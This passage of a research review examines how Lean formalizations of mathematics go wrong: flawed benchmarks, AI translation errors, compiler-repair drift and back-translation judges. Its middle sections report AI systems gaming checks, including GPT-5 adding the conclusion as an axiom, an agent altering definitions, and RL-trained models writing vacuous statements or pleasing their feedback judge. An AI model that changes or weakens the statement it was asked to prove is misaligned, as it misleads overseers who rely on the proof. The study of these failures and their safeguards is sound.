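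Translation errors can't account for all of that. Lean experts judged 90.6% of Kimina's translations of this test set faithful (an automated judge gave 98.4%), so about 23 were unfaithful. The remaining losses presumably come from the benchmark's English statements, which sometimes differed from the original contest problems. For example, the English version of the 1997 IMO problem included the three solutions.

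This also explains most of the improvement on v2s. The auditors made the English clearer and more explicit about what to prove, so the comparison produced fewer mismatches. The models had not become better at mathematics, since the same two produced both results. For example, one problem in the original used a row of dots for an infinite nested square root. After the auditors replaced the dots with an explicit sequence and its limit, Kimina translated the problem correctly.

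The paper's abstract and introduction give several other percentages. All of them refer to the stricter scoring rule, and the closest results on the test sets are these:

| Headline figure | Closest result | Autoformalizer and prover | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 36% (abstract) | 36.9% | Herald, Goedel-V2-7B | Original |
| 40% (abstract) | 40.2% | Kimina, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Original |
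| 70% (abstract) | 69.7% | Kimina, Goedel-V2-7B | v2s |
| 34.8% (introduction) | 35.2% | Kimina, Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | Original |

The abstract describes the 36% as the best the pipeline can do, but the best result on the original test set is 49.2%. The abstract's reported improvement from 40% to 70% also compares two different provers. Either prover alone improves by about 20 percentage points, which is still large.

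### Why provers can now exceed 99%

Errors in a benchmark can raise or lower a prover's score. When Ospanov and colleagues gave provers the Lean statements directly, Goedel-V2 proved 42 of the 45 excessively simplified statements in the original test set, but only 36 of their v2s replacements. On the validation set, it proved 31 of the 36 simplified statements and only 19 of the replacements. It also proved 8 of the 13 test problems that had been impossible before the corrections. The simplifications mattered more overall, and its score fell from 82.0% on the original test set to 74.2% on v2s.

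Those scores are out of date. According to *Formal Conjectures*, provers now routinely solve over 99% of miniF2F, and open-weight provers (those whose parameters anyone can download) are close behind. In the version of the test set that the auditors started from, 13 of the 244 statements were unprovable, so no prover could have solved more than 231, or 94.7%. The 99% results must come from versions in which somebody had repaired most of the unprovable statements, or from scoring rules that allow for them.

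In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) list five widely used variants of miniF2F besides the two new ones, including one from Harmonic and one in which the Kimina team repaired five unprovable theorems. They note that papers often don't specify which variant they used, so two scores on "miniF2F" may not refer to the same theorems.

The benchmark is therefore close to useless for ranking provers, but its errors may still affect new models. Developers often reuse the validation set as training data, so a model can learn from pairs of English and Lean statements that don't match. There is also some evidence that autoformalizers had seen the original problems. With a single attempt per problem, Kimina's accuracy as judged by experts fell from 88.1% on the original test set to 79.5% on v2s, while o4-mini's rose from 46.3% to 51.6%. Ospanov and colleagues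 suggest that contamination (test problems in the training data) may explain this.

### Human-written statements in other benchmarks

ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises, has a higher error rate than miniF2F. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, inspected its published Lean 4 versions by hand and found mistakes in 118 entries, or 31.8%. They released a corrected version, ProofNet#. *ReForm*'s annotators put the rate at 38.5%, perhaps because they were stricter or used a different version. Both teams examined the statements directly and found roughly a third of them wrong, which is fairly strong evidence.

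Classifying a single statement can still be difficult, even for specialists. One ProofNet exercise concerns a linear map T from a finite-dimensional vector space V. The task is to show that V has a subspace U that meets the null space of T only at zero and on which T takes all of its values. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", and Ammanamanchi and colleagues list this as a missing hypothesis that the result needs, but the result holds without it. Lean's ordinary mathematics includes the axiom of choice, which implies that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, whatever the dimension. A complement of the null space can serve as U. The Lean statement is therefore a true and more general theorem, and a proof of it also solves the exercise.

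The same paper reports the widest search for errors so far. Its automatic checkers examined 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total, and produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 have mechanical confirmation of a serious fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. The paper cautions that neither number gives an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several versions. Many findings are also only warnings, such as one about a division with no visible guarantee that the denominator is nonzero. The checkers miss any error that leaves a sensible-looking theorem with a different meaning.

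One case from ProverBench, a set of 325 problems, shows how errors can accumulate. The English says that the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy are given by x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. This is already wrong. Substituting y = u + 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so x and u should change places in the formula. The Lean version copies this mistake and adds two more:

```lean
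theorem general_solution_quadratic_equation
    (x y : ℤ) (u : ℤ) (n : ℕ) :
    x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4 * x * y →
      x + u * Real.sqrt 3 = (2 + Real.sqrt 3)^n
```

The statement doesn't connect u with y − 2x, and it requires the formula to hold for every n, when each solution should have its own n. For x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0, the statement implies that 0 = 1. Correcting only the English formula would still leave the theorem false.

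### How often AI translations are wrong

The human-written statements set a low standard for AI systems to match. Experts graded ReForm-8B, the smaller version of the autoformalizer, and found that 86.1% of its translations for the miniF2F test set and 69.4% for ProofNet compiled and were faithful. On these figures, it did slightly better than the people who wrote the benchmarks, but its developers ran the evaluation, and the human error rates cover more than the test sets.

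Most of the failures on ProofNet did not compile, so nobody would rely on them. Translations that compile but are wrong matter more here. Combining the experts' figures with the published compile rates gives about 30 unfaithful statements among 240 that compiled for miniF2F, and 17 among 146 for ProofNet, which is close to 12% in both cases.

Mohammad and Sheikh report a higher rate for more advanced material. In a pilot study, 19% of a leading autoformalizer's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in at least one way. This is weak evidence, because the paper gives no sample size for that figure and the section it cites for the pilot describes something else. Elsewhere it mentions a pilot of 400 outputs, but it's unclear whether this was the same one. A separate sample of 384 AI translations, which two experts labelled independently, had an error rate of 19.4%. The work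 appeared at a workshop, and the rows of its main benchmark table add up to 2,132 pairs, while the text gives 2,183.

Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *MathAtlas*, tested a wider range of graduate mathematics. They extracted about 52,000 theorems, definitions, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 textbooks and asked for translations of the statements and definitions. The best system on theorem statements was again ReForm-8B, but only 19.0% of its output compiled, and a model judge considered only 48.4% of that faithful. Overall, the paper counts 9.8% of its translations as correct. For definitions, the best system reached 16.7%. (The introduction gives slightly higher figures, 10.5% and 20.3%.)

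So the same autoformalizer went from about 12% unfaithful among compiled statements to more than half when the mathematics became harder. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because human experts judged the first set of statements and a model judged the second. On 200 human-labelled items, the model judged about 75% of theorem statements and 80% of definitions correctly. If it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected statements at the same rate, the true share of faithful statements would be about 47%, close to the reported one, but its errors may well lean one way. ReForm's training also used a smaller judge from the same family, CriticLean, which could lead this judge to overrate ReForm's output.

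Still, the judge can't account for the whole drop, because the compile rate, which Lean measures exactly, fell just as sharply. Advanced statements depend on chains of concepts, and Mathlib lacks some of them, so an autoformalizer may have to supply definitions before it can write the theorem. Patel and colleagues traced these dependencies through the textbooks and picked out about 700 items with the longest chains. The best system translated 2.6% of them correctly.

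## Do AI provers drift towards statements that are easier to prove?

Translation error rates are measured before anyone tries to prove the statements. People who rely on machine-checked results mostly see the statements that a prover managed to prove, which are a biased sample.

Suppose an autoformalizer translates 1,000 claims. Of the formal statements, 900 are faithful, 50 have become trivial, like version C of the extreme value theorem, and 50 have become unprovable. A prover then proves all the trivial statements and some share of the faithful ones, depending on how hard the claims are:

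| | Statements | Proved, if the prover manages 20% of the faithful ones | Proved, if it manages 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 900 | 180 | 18 |
| Trivial | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Unprovable | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong share of the proved statements | | 50 of 230 (22%) | 50 of 68 (74%) |

The numbers are made up, but the pattern is general. The translator is equally good in both columns, and only the difficulty of the claims differs. If the prover proves a fraction p of the faithful statements, the share of proved statements that are unfaithful is 50/(50 + 900p), which approaches 100% as p approaches zero. So the harder the intended theorem is to prove, the weaker a proof is as evidence that the formal statement is faithful. If the intended claims are false, p is zero and all the proved statements are unfaithful.

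Provers do succeed more often on statements that have lost some of their content, as Goedel-V2 did on miniF2F.

Retrying makes the problem worse. Suppose that the prover can prove 20 of the 1,000 claims if they are translated correctly, and that after each failure the system translates the claim again, with the same 5% chance of producing a trivial statement. After ten rounds it will have proved about 413 statements, and about 394 (95%) will be mistranslations.

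In this calculation, the translator errs at random, and neither system behaves differently when the claims get harder. A system could also drift in a stronger sense, by writing certain statements because they pass. Optimisation pressure can cause this when a repair loop or a training reward favours statements that pass a check, regardless of their meaning. The drift would be intentional if the system also recognised that a statement was wrong and chose it because it would pass.

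### An experiment with logic problems

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for the stronger kind of drift. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in English, 203 from a dataset called FOLIO and 100 from another called Multi-LogiEval. Each problem consists of some premises and a conclusion. The model decides whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain given the premises, and supports a definite answer with a Lean proof. Mathlib has no vocabulary for such problems, so the model invents its own and states each premise as an axiom. One of the examples in the prompts concerns a blue cat:

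```lean
axiom obj : Type
axiom Cat : obj
axiom Blue : obj → Prop
axiom Nice : obj → Prop
axiom T1 : Blue Cat
axiom R1 : ∀ x : obj, Blue x → Nice x
theorem cat_nice : Nice Cat := R1 Cat T1
```

A model that failed to find this proof could write `axiom h : Nice Cat` and prove the theorem with `h`, and Lean would accept that too. In ordinary Mathlib work, `#print axioms` would reveal the added axiom, but here the premises are also axioms, so `h` would not stand out in the list.

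Kim and colleagues define formalization gaming as an unfaithful formalization that lets a proof compile when a faithful one would not have. The definition depends only on the outcome, so the model need not have intended to cheat. A mistranslation that prevents a proof doesn't count.

In the single-pass design, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together, with up to three attempts to get them to compile. In the first of three conditions, the model chose its own answer. In the second, it had to prove a specified answer or report failure. The third added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the example of a model reporting failure. The second and third conditions tested each problem with both "true" and "false" as the specified answer, because a faithful formalization should not allow proofs of both.

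Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled. When free to choose, the models answered "uncertain" in 27–43% of cases, and 94–98% of their definite answers were right. When told what to prove, they reported failure 40–76% of the time, which is often correct because at least one of the two directions should be impossible. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the formalization faithful in 95 of 124 wrong definite answers. Most of the FOLIO problems that a model "proved" in both directions were themselves faulty. In one story, the premises were that James works in the lab and that he doesn't.

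The researchers concluded that there was no systematic gaming in this design. The hint may have had some effect, since 17 of 49 wrong answers with the hint came from unfaithful formalizations (35%), compared with 12 of 75 in the other two conditions (16%), but these numbers are small. The tests are also best at detecting unfaithfulness that leads to a wrong or contradictory answer, so they could easily miss an unfaithful formalization that happened to give the right answer.

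### Separating the statement from the proof

In the two-stage design, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` for the proof. In a second call it received this "locked" formalization along with the English, and an instruction to replace the `sorry` and change nothing else. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. The researchers set aside two cases from faulty problems, and the judge sorted the other 105:

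| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| A common-sense fact missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| Something that contradicts the other axioms, so that anything follows | 12 |
| Other errors | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

On most of the affected problems, GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not in others. The runs with added axioms took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the rest, which suggests that GPT-5 tended to add axioms after an earlier proof attempt failed.

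DeepSeek-R1 altered axioms only twice. Its errors came in the first stage, where there was no earlier version to compare the axioms with. One problem has a premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule, missing from the premises, that connects winning in a place with winning at the event held there. GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate, could not finish the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise and the conclusion into the same formula, which made the proof immediate, and the judge did not flag this. The mistranslation is mild, because many readers would interpret the premise that way, but the proof no longer tests the inference.

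Kim and colleagues conclude that separating the two stages moves unfaithfulness elsewhere without resolving it. That is true of their setup, but their lock was only an instruction in a prompt. A rule-based comparison of the two files found all 107 additions, and an enforced lock like the one `comparator` provides would have blocked them. Such a lock would not stop errors like DeepSeek-R1's, which are in the statement before it is locked. It is unclear how common these errors are. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found six subtle errors that it had missed. Both models are also more than a year old.

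### How compiler-guided repair changes a statement

Many autoformalizers draft a statement, read Lean's error messages, and revise until the statement compiles. The messages are about names, types and syntax, so deleting the part that causes an error removes the error just as well as expressing that part correctly.

Zhang and colleagues give an example from complex analysis. The claim is that an analytic function g on a region Z has a logarithm exactly when (1) g is never zero on Z, and (2) g sends every loop in Z to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. Their agent wrote condition (2) like this:

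```lean
∀ x : ↑Z, ∀ γ : Path x x,
  ∃ γ₀ : Path (g (x : ℂ)) (g (x : ℂ)),
    Path.Homotopic γ₀ (Path.refl _)
```

The first line introduces a loop γ, but the rest never uses it. Condition (2) requires only that some loop γ₀ can shrink to a point, so it always holds, because a loop that never leaves its starting point will do. The agent likely switched to "some loop" because that needs no continuity proof, whereas Lean reports an error if the agent writes the image of γ under g without proving that g is continuous along γ.

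The resulting theorem is that g has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero. This is false, because g(z) = z is never zero on the plane without the origin but has no logarithm there. The agent's change made the statement easier to compile but impossible to prove. The same happened in another of their examples, where a set of matrices closed under products and inverses was supposed to contain the identity. Mathlib defines the inverse of a singular matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample.

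Compiler feedback alone pushes statements towards whatever compiles, not towards what is easy to prove. Some statements that compile are trivial and others are false. The prover can prove the trivial ones but not the false ones, so the trivial ones get through. If the prover's failures were also sent back to the translator, that feedback would probably push statements towards triviality directly.

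### How often repair goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues built an agent on GPT-5.2 and used it to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks. The agent could compile its work, search Mathlib and the web, and get a draft from the Herald autoformalizer. The researchers accepted an output if it compiled and two model judges each scored it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Of the outputs, 198 (87.2%) compiled, but only 131 (57.7%) met the full criterion.

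Three blinded reviewers then checked all 67 outputs that had compiled but failed. A majority judged 54 of them unfaithful and the other 13 faithful. A separate reviewer checked 70 of the accepted outputs and judged 67 faithful. The researchers estimate from these audits that about 30% of the agent's compiling outputs were unfaithful.

To see which tools were responsible, they ran the agent with every combination of the three. These are five of the eight results:

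| Tools | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Search | 109 | 80 | 29 |
| Compiler feedback | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| Compiler feedback and search | 189 | 132 | 57 |
| All three | 198 | 131 | 67 |

Compiler feedback on its own added 82 accepted statements and 67 that compiled but were rejected, so the accepted share of compiling statements fell from 83% to 63%. Averaged over all the combinations, feedback raised the compile rate by 49.3 percentage points, of which 22.1 came from rejected statements.

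Most of the damage came from statements that GPT-5.2 had previously failed to translate into anything that compiled, which accounted for at least 59 of the 76 rejected outputs. For these, feedback led the model to produce a wrong statement that compiled instead of one that failed with an error, which is worse for anyone who takes compilation as a sign of success. Only 8 of the 45 statements accepted without tools were no longer accepted with feedback.

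Among runs with compiler feedback, the judges accepted 83% of those that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Drift doesn't explain all of this decline, because harder statements take more steps and the figures include runs that never compiled. But the loop did little to prevent drift. A run ended as soon as Lean reported success, and although the prompt asked the agent to check the statement's meaning first, nothing enforced this.

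Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) write in *SAGE* that a model given only compiler feedback often gets a statement to compile by dropping or trivializing hypotheses. Their results suggest a milder problem. On competition problems with solutions supplied, compiler feedback raised the share of outputs that compiled and passed an independent model judge from 54.3% to 74.3%. The share that compiled but failed the judge rose only from 18.7% to 21.7%.

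Newer models also seem to make far fewer of these errors. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools on the same textbook statements. The models' translations compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, respectively, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, rejected 54 of the translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and attributed only four to translation errors and most of the others to mistakes by the judge.

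The same selection calculation applies to a judge. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. Then 79% of its rejections are correct if 30% of the statements are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct if 1% of the statements are unfaithful.

The figure of four is not fully reliable. Opus reviewed its own outputs, the review process had missed about one in six human-confirmed errors in an earlier test, and nobody reviewed the outputs that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training. The result is still fairly good evidence that a 30% error rate is out of date for textbook mathematics, but it provides little evidence about research mathematics or claims that need new definitions.

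### Agents that edit the target

An agent working on a proof can also change the theorem partway through. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a mathematician who wants to formalize existing AI safety research reports that Claude Code occasionally changed definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. The mathematician proposes having a person write the definitions and theorem statements without AI assistance and using AI mostly for the proofs.

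Developers of proving agents have added safeguards against the same problem. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes the statement and any new definitions. These are reviewed against the original text, then stay fixed while another agent looks for a proof. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), a language model checks each proof, and the first item on its checklist is whether the theorem statement is unchanged.

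*FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a stricter check, meant to catch accidental changes to a statement that someone reading the source code can miss. Before the agent starts, the system computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the kernel's version of every existing declaration. It recomputes the hashes when the agent stops, and if any has changed, it rejects the work and tells the agent to restore the original.

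These precautions show that developers have met the problem or expect it, but not how often it occurs. The Manifund report is one person's experience. Locking a statement also doesn't ensure that it was good to begin with. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) checks every proof for tampering with the theorem. But when its developers judged a benchmark's official statement to be inconsistent with the English version, they replaced it with one written by their own model, so the model was tested on some theorems it had written itself.

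### Rewards for whatever passes

Training can cause more drift than a repair loop, because it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained autoformalizers with a reward of 1 if a statement compiled and a model judge rated it consistent with the original problem, and 0 otherwise. This raised a small model's accuracy on ProofNet from 4% to 26%. Without the judge, the model quickly learned to answer every problem with the same simple, irrelevant statement, which always compiled. Without the compiler check, it learned to copy the English problem into its answer, which satisfied the judge but wasn't a formalization.

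A reward based on proofs can cause drift without any intent if the reward has a gap. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned rewards for programs that a verifier could prove correct against a given specification. The specification for one task, Cowbell Packing, required only that the result not be negative, so the verifier correctly accepted a program that returned a constant, and the program earned the full reward.

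*SpecRL* (2026) instead fixes the program and has the model write the specification, which is closer to the situation of an AI system that states its own safety theorem. The specifications `ensures true`, which allows any result, and `requires false`, which applies to no input, are both easy to verify. Training gives them zero reward, because otherwise a vacuous specification that verifies could score higher than a meaningful one that fails, and the model might learn to write vacuous ones.

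Adding a judge that checks meaning helps, but the system then optimizes for that judge's approval too. Hirtz and colleagues let their system revise its statements using feedback from a model judge and measured the results with a second, independent one. Before this feedback, the two judges passed almost the same share of outputs, 73.3% and 74.3%. Afterwards, the judge that gave the feedback passed 96.3% and the independent judge passed 76.3%. Most of the apparent improvement was specific to the judge that gave the feedback.

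### Is there any evidence of intent?

There is little evidence that models knowingly choose wrong statements, and some evidence against it. In the medals problem, GPT-5 had a proof that compiled, but it acknowledged that the axiom it had added was illegitimate and answered "uncertain". A system trying to pass off the proof as genuine would have answered "true".

DeepSeek-R1's behaviour on the same problem is harder to interpret. It wrote in its reasoning trace that reading the premise as being about the event "would make the theorem trivial", and then chose that reading. This could be a knowing shortcut, or the model may have thought the reading was correct. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated a conclusion about a design *by* Max as one about a design that Max adores. Its reasoning arrived at "uncertain", but it answered "true", which looks more like confusion than a plan. The model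 judge missed that error as well.

The Manifund proposal calls current systems "only a little adversarial" when they formalize definitions. None of the experiments above tested a model that had a reason to make people believe a particular false claim. Such a model would gain little by adding the conclusion as an axiom, because comparing two files exposes it. It would look for an error that a reviewer is likely to miss. The proposal includes a test of how well people can spot malicious formalizations, but only as a speculative idea if time remains.

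## Can translating a statement back into English expose a mistake?

Back-translation can help a reader who doesn't know Lean find mistakes in a formal statement. A language model translates the statement into English, and a person or another model compares the result with the original claim. If the two differ in meaning, there is a mistake in the translation into Lean, the translation back into English, or both.

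Developers first used the technique to produce training data. They had models describe existing Lean theorems in English, then trained autoformalizers on the resulting pairs. The creators of a dataset called Lean Workbook later used it to filter new translations, and Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Herald*, adopted their procedure for the Herald autoformalizer:

1. Herald translates the English problem into Lean.
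2. Lean checks that the translation compiles.
3. InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, a small model trained on mathematics, translates the Lean code back into English.
4. DeepSeek Chat v2.5 compares this English with the original and decides whether the two problems are the same.

Herald makes 128 attempts at each problem. The problem counts as correctly translated if any attempt passes steps 2 and 4.

One of the test problems is to show that a closed subspace of a normal space is normal. (In a normal space, any two closed sets that don't overlap lie inside open sets that don't overlap.) Apart from the theorem's name and the order of the assumptions, Herald wrote:

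```lean
theorem closed_subspace {X : Type*} [TopologicalSpace X] [NormalSpace X]
    {S : Set X} (T : Set S) (hT : IsClosed T) : NormalSpace S
```

The theorem should be about a closed subspace S, but the assumption `hT` makes a different set, T, closed. Since T isn't used anywhere else, the theorem covers every subspace S, closed or not, and is false. The back-translator left out T and wrote that every subspace of a normal space is normal. DeepSeek noticed that the word "closed" was missing and rejected the translation.

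### Why the judge passed almost everything

Gao and colleagues reported that Herald translated 96.7% of the miniF2F test set correctly. In their audit of the benchmark, Ospanov and colleagues repeated the measurement with a newer DeepSeek model in step 4, and had Lean experts grade translations too. These are the results on the original test set:

| Autoformalizer | Attempts per problem | Passed by the automated judge | Passed by the experts |
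|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

With one attempt, the judge was stricter than the experts, as it was in seven of the paper's eight single-attempt comparisons. With 128 attempts, it was far more lenient. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that more attempts make the judge more likely to hallucinate, and that it is more conservative with only one. But the judge compares one pair of texts at a time, so it is hard to see how the number of attempts could affect its behaviour.

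A simpler explanation is that the two percentages are based on different sets of translations. With 128 attempts, the judge passes a problem if it accepts any of them, while the experts graded only the first attempt that compiled. If the first attempt to compile was wrong and the twentieth was right, the judge could correctly pass a problem that the experts failed. The gap of 35 percentage points for Herald therefore does not measure how often the judge was wrong.

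The rule also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Suppose that every attempt at a problem is unfaithful and that the judge wrongly accepts each one with probability 3%, independently of the others. The chance that it rejects all 128 is 0.97¹²⁸, or about 2%, so the problem passes 98% of the time. The table gives the chance of at least one wrong acceptance for other error rates and numbers of attempts:

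| Unfaithful attempts | Judge wrongly accepts 3% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% | 1% |
| 32 | 62% | 28% | 3% |
| 128 | 98% | 72% | 12% |

To keep the chance below 5% over 128 attempts, the judge could wrongly accept only about one unfaithful statement in 2,500.

Repeated attempts also hide the judge's wrong rejections of faithful translations. With one attempt, the judge passed 58.6% of Kimina's translations when 88.1% were faithful, so it must have rejected at least a third of the faithful ones. Those rejections matter much less when the autoformalizer can try again 127 times. Both effects push the pass rate towards 100%, whatever the quality of the translations. On the audit's six problem sets, the judge's figures for Kimina with 128 attempts are all between 98.4% and 99.6%, while the experts' figures range from 75.4% to 91.0%. When the auditors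 restored the original contest wording of the test set, the experts' figure fell by 15 points and the judge's didn't change.

The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent, which is too simple. If an autoformalizer repeats the same mistake every time, the judge may accept all the attempts or none. The chance of a wrong acceptance is then closer to the figure for a single attempt.

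A 3% error rate is realistic, at least for older models. In *FormalAlign*, Lu, Wan and colleagues (2025) altered Lean statements, for example by changing a constant, an exponent or the type of a variable, and tested judges on a set with 21 altered statements for each faithful one. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4 wrongly accepted just under 3% of the altered miniF2F statements. The real rate may have been a little lower, since one of the alterations only adds an unused variable, which doesn't change a statement's meaning. But many of the alterations were cruder than the errors that autoformalizers make, so the rate for those errors may be higher.

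FormalAlign was an early attempt to do without back-translation. It is a small model whose score combines how well it predicts the Lean text from the English with how similar its internal representations of the two are. On miniF2F, it wrongly accepted about half as many altered statements as GPT-4, but it also rejected more than a third of the faithful ones. It's unclear which was better overall. According to the abstract, FormalAlign beat GPT-4 at picking the faithful statement from a set of candidates on the validation problems (66.4% against 64.3%), but the paper's results table gives GPT-4 67.2%.

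### What an acceptance is worth

Gao and colleagues tested the judge's acceptances. They ran Herald 128 times on each of the 185 problems in the ProofNet validation set, and experts graded the first translation that the judge accepted for each problem. Of the 151 accepted translations, 101 were correct, 24 had minor errors and 26 had major ones, so about a third had errors. This is better evidence about the judge than the audit's figures for 128 attempts, because the experts graded the same translations that the judge had accepted.

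The share of accepted translations that are wrong depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as on the judge. Suppose a judge accepts 3% of unfaithful translations and two thirds of faithful ones. If 80% of the attempts at a problem are faithful, the first accepted translation is wrong about 1% of the time. If only 2% are faithful, it is wrong 69% of the time. Retrying until a translation passes is therefore fairly safe for problems that the autoformalizer usually gets right, but unsafe for hard problems, where a check matters most.

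Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is less reliable than human experts. They argue that it still compares autoformalizers fairly, because it makes similar mistakes for each of them, and that it is one of the few practical options for large datasets. That is a reasonable defence of a benchmark score, but someone who wants to rely on a particular theorem needs to know whether it is among the wrong third.

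### How errors survive the round trip

Some errors go undetected because the back-translator relies on names and comments. One of Herald's 151 accepted translations contained no theorem. Herald had written the problem and an attempted proof as comments, which Lean ignores, so the file compiled. It then passed the comparison because the comments were about the right problem.

A model can also mistranslate a statement when it sees a name without the definition behind it. Mathlib has a theorem, `Gamma 0 = ⊥`, about certain groups of integer matrices called congruence subgroups. In an older dataset, a model that received only this short form invented a definition in which Gamma turns a number k into a matrix with k on its diagonal. The English was fluent but unrelated to the theorem. When Gao and colleagues supplied the full name, `CongruenceSubgroup.Gamma`, and descriptions of the definitions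 involved, their model translated the theorem correctly. The same problem could hide an error in a new definition. If someone defines `SafeShutdown` badly, a back-translator that sees only the name will probably write "shuts down safely".

Lean's treatment of undeclared names caused another of the accepted errors. The problem was to prove that the polynomial x² + y² − 1 is irreducible, and the theorem that Herald stated was:

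```lean
Irreducible (X^2 + Y^2 - 1 : Polynomial ℚ)
```

In this file, Lean treats `X` and `Y` as two arbitrary polynomials, not as the variables of a polynomial, so the theorem is that X² + Y² − 1 is irreducible for every choice of X and Y. This is false, since X = 1 and Y = 0 give zero. But the obvious English translation is "X² + Y² − 1 is irreducible", which matches the original problem.

Back-translators also tend to write a more familiar theorem than the one they are given. One ProofNet problem is to show that if a product of nonempty spaces is regular (another separation property), then each of the spaces is regular. Herald translated it correctly, but the back-translator wrote the more familiar converse, that a product of regular spaces is regular, and the judge rejected the translation. This tendency could also hide a mistake. If the problem had been the familiar theorem and Herald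 had reversed it, the same back-translation would have matched the problem.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, found a similar tendency when models translate English into Lean. They changed a single number, symbol or step in English problems and proofs, sometimes making them wrong, and gave them to seven models to translate. When the change was to a number or symbol in the proof, five of the models restored the original in over 90% of the classifiable outputs in nearly every test. Even ProofBridge, which was trained for this task, translated "Rewrite 4 as 5²" using 2² instead. The models usually followed changes to the problem statement more closely, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still restored the original in 73–86% of those cases. This is only indirect evidence about back-translation, because the models were writing Lean, not reading it.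 But if a model corrected a faulty Lean statement in the same way while translating it back into English, the error would not appear in the translation.

An autoformalizer and a back-translator may also make the same mistake. If both associate an English phrase with the same wrong Lean expression, the back-translation will match the original English despite the error. The ProofNet experiment is weak evidence of this. Gao and colleagues also tested their back-translator, InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, as an autoformalizer. Of its 72 accepted translations, 30 were wrong (42%), compared with 33% for Herald. The difference could easily be due to chance, or to InternLM being a worse autoformalizer.

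In other cases, the English is accurate by ordinary standards but omits a Lean convention. In miniF2F's flawed cube-root problem, for example, `r ^ (1/3 : ℝ)` would naturally be translated as "the cube root of r", which doesn't reveal that Mathlib gives an unexpected value when r is negative. Lu and colleagues created a similar case by altering a statement about a cone with a base area of 30 and a height of 13/2, changing the type of its variables from real numbers to integers. In Lean's integers, 13/2 is 6 and 1/3 is 0, so the volume formula gives zero. Another hypothesis requires the volume to be positive, so the altered statement is vacuous, although its equations look unchanged.

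English can also be too vague to show a difference. An exercise asks for a proof that 1729 is the smallest positive integer that is the sum of two different cubes in two ways. The judge accepted a version equivalent to this one:

```lean
IsLeast {n : ℕ | ∃ a b c d : ℤ,
    n = a^3 + b^3 ∧ n = c^3 + d^3 ∧ a ≠ c} 1729
```

The experts classed it as a minor error because the condition a ≠ c doesn't rule out writing the same two cubes in the opposite order. Their explanation doesn't mention a more basic problem, which is that the statement allows negative numbers and zero. Since 0 = 1³ + (−1)³ = 2³ + (−2)³, the smallest such number is 0 and the statement is false. A back-translator could reasonably describe the set as "numbers that are the sum of two cubes in two ways", which would hide both mistakes.

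### Judging a statement clause by clause

Some newer judges skip the English and compare the claim with the Lean code in smaller pieces. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, describe a system that looks for errors in English proofs by translating individual steps into Lean. Before it counts a Lean proof as evidence, a model lists the assumptions and conclusions that the statement should contain and gives each a score from 0 to 1, depending on whether the Lean version preserves, omits or changes it. The average scores for the premises (P) and the conclusion (C) are combined with a score for the statement as a whole (H), which covers problems such as a reversed implication or a vacuous statement:

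S = √(P × C) × H

This should work well on version C of the extreme value theorem, which has all the premises but the wrong conclusion, because a conclusion score (C) of zero makes the whole score zero. A missing premise lowers the score much less. If a statement omits one of ten premises but is otherwise perfect, P is 0.9 and the total is still 0.95. The system therefore needs its other safeguards, including H and a separate threshold for critical components. Version B is even harder to catch, because a list of premises drawn up from the English may not include the missing one.

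With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve correctly identified the first wrong step, or that there was none, for 81.4% of 350 olympiad problems, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. These figures measure the whole system, so they don't show how accurate the clause-by-clause scores are.

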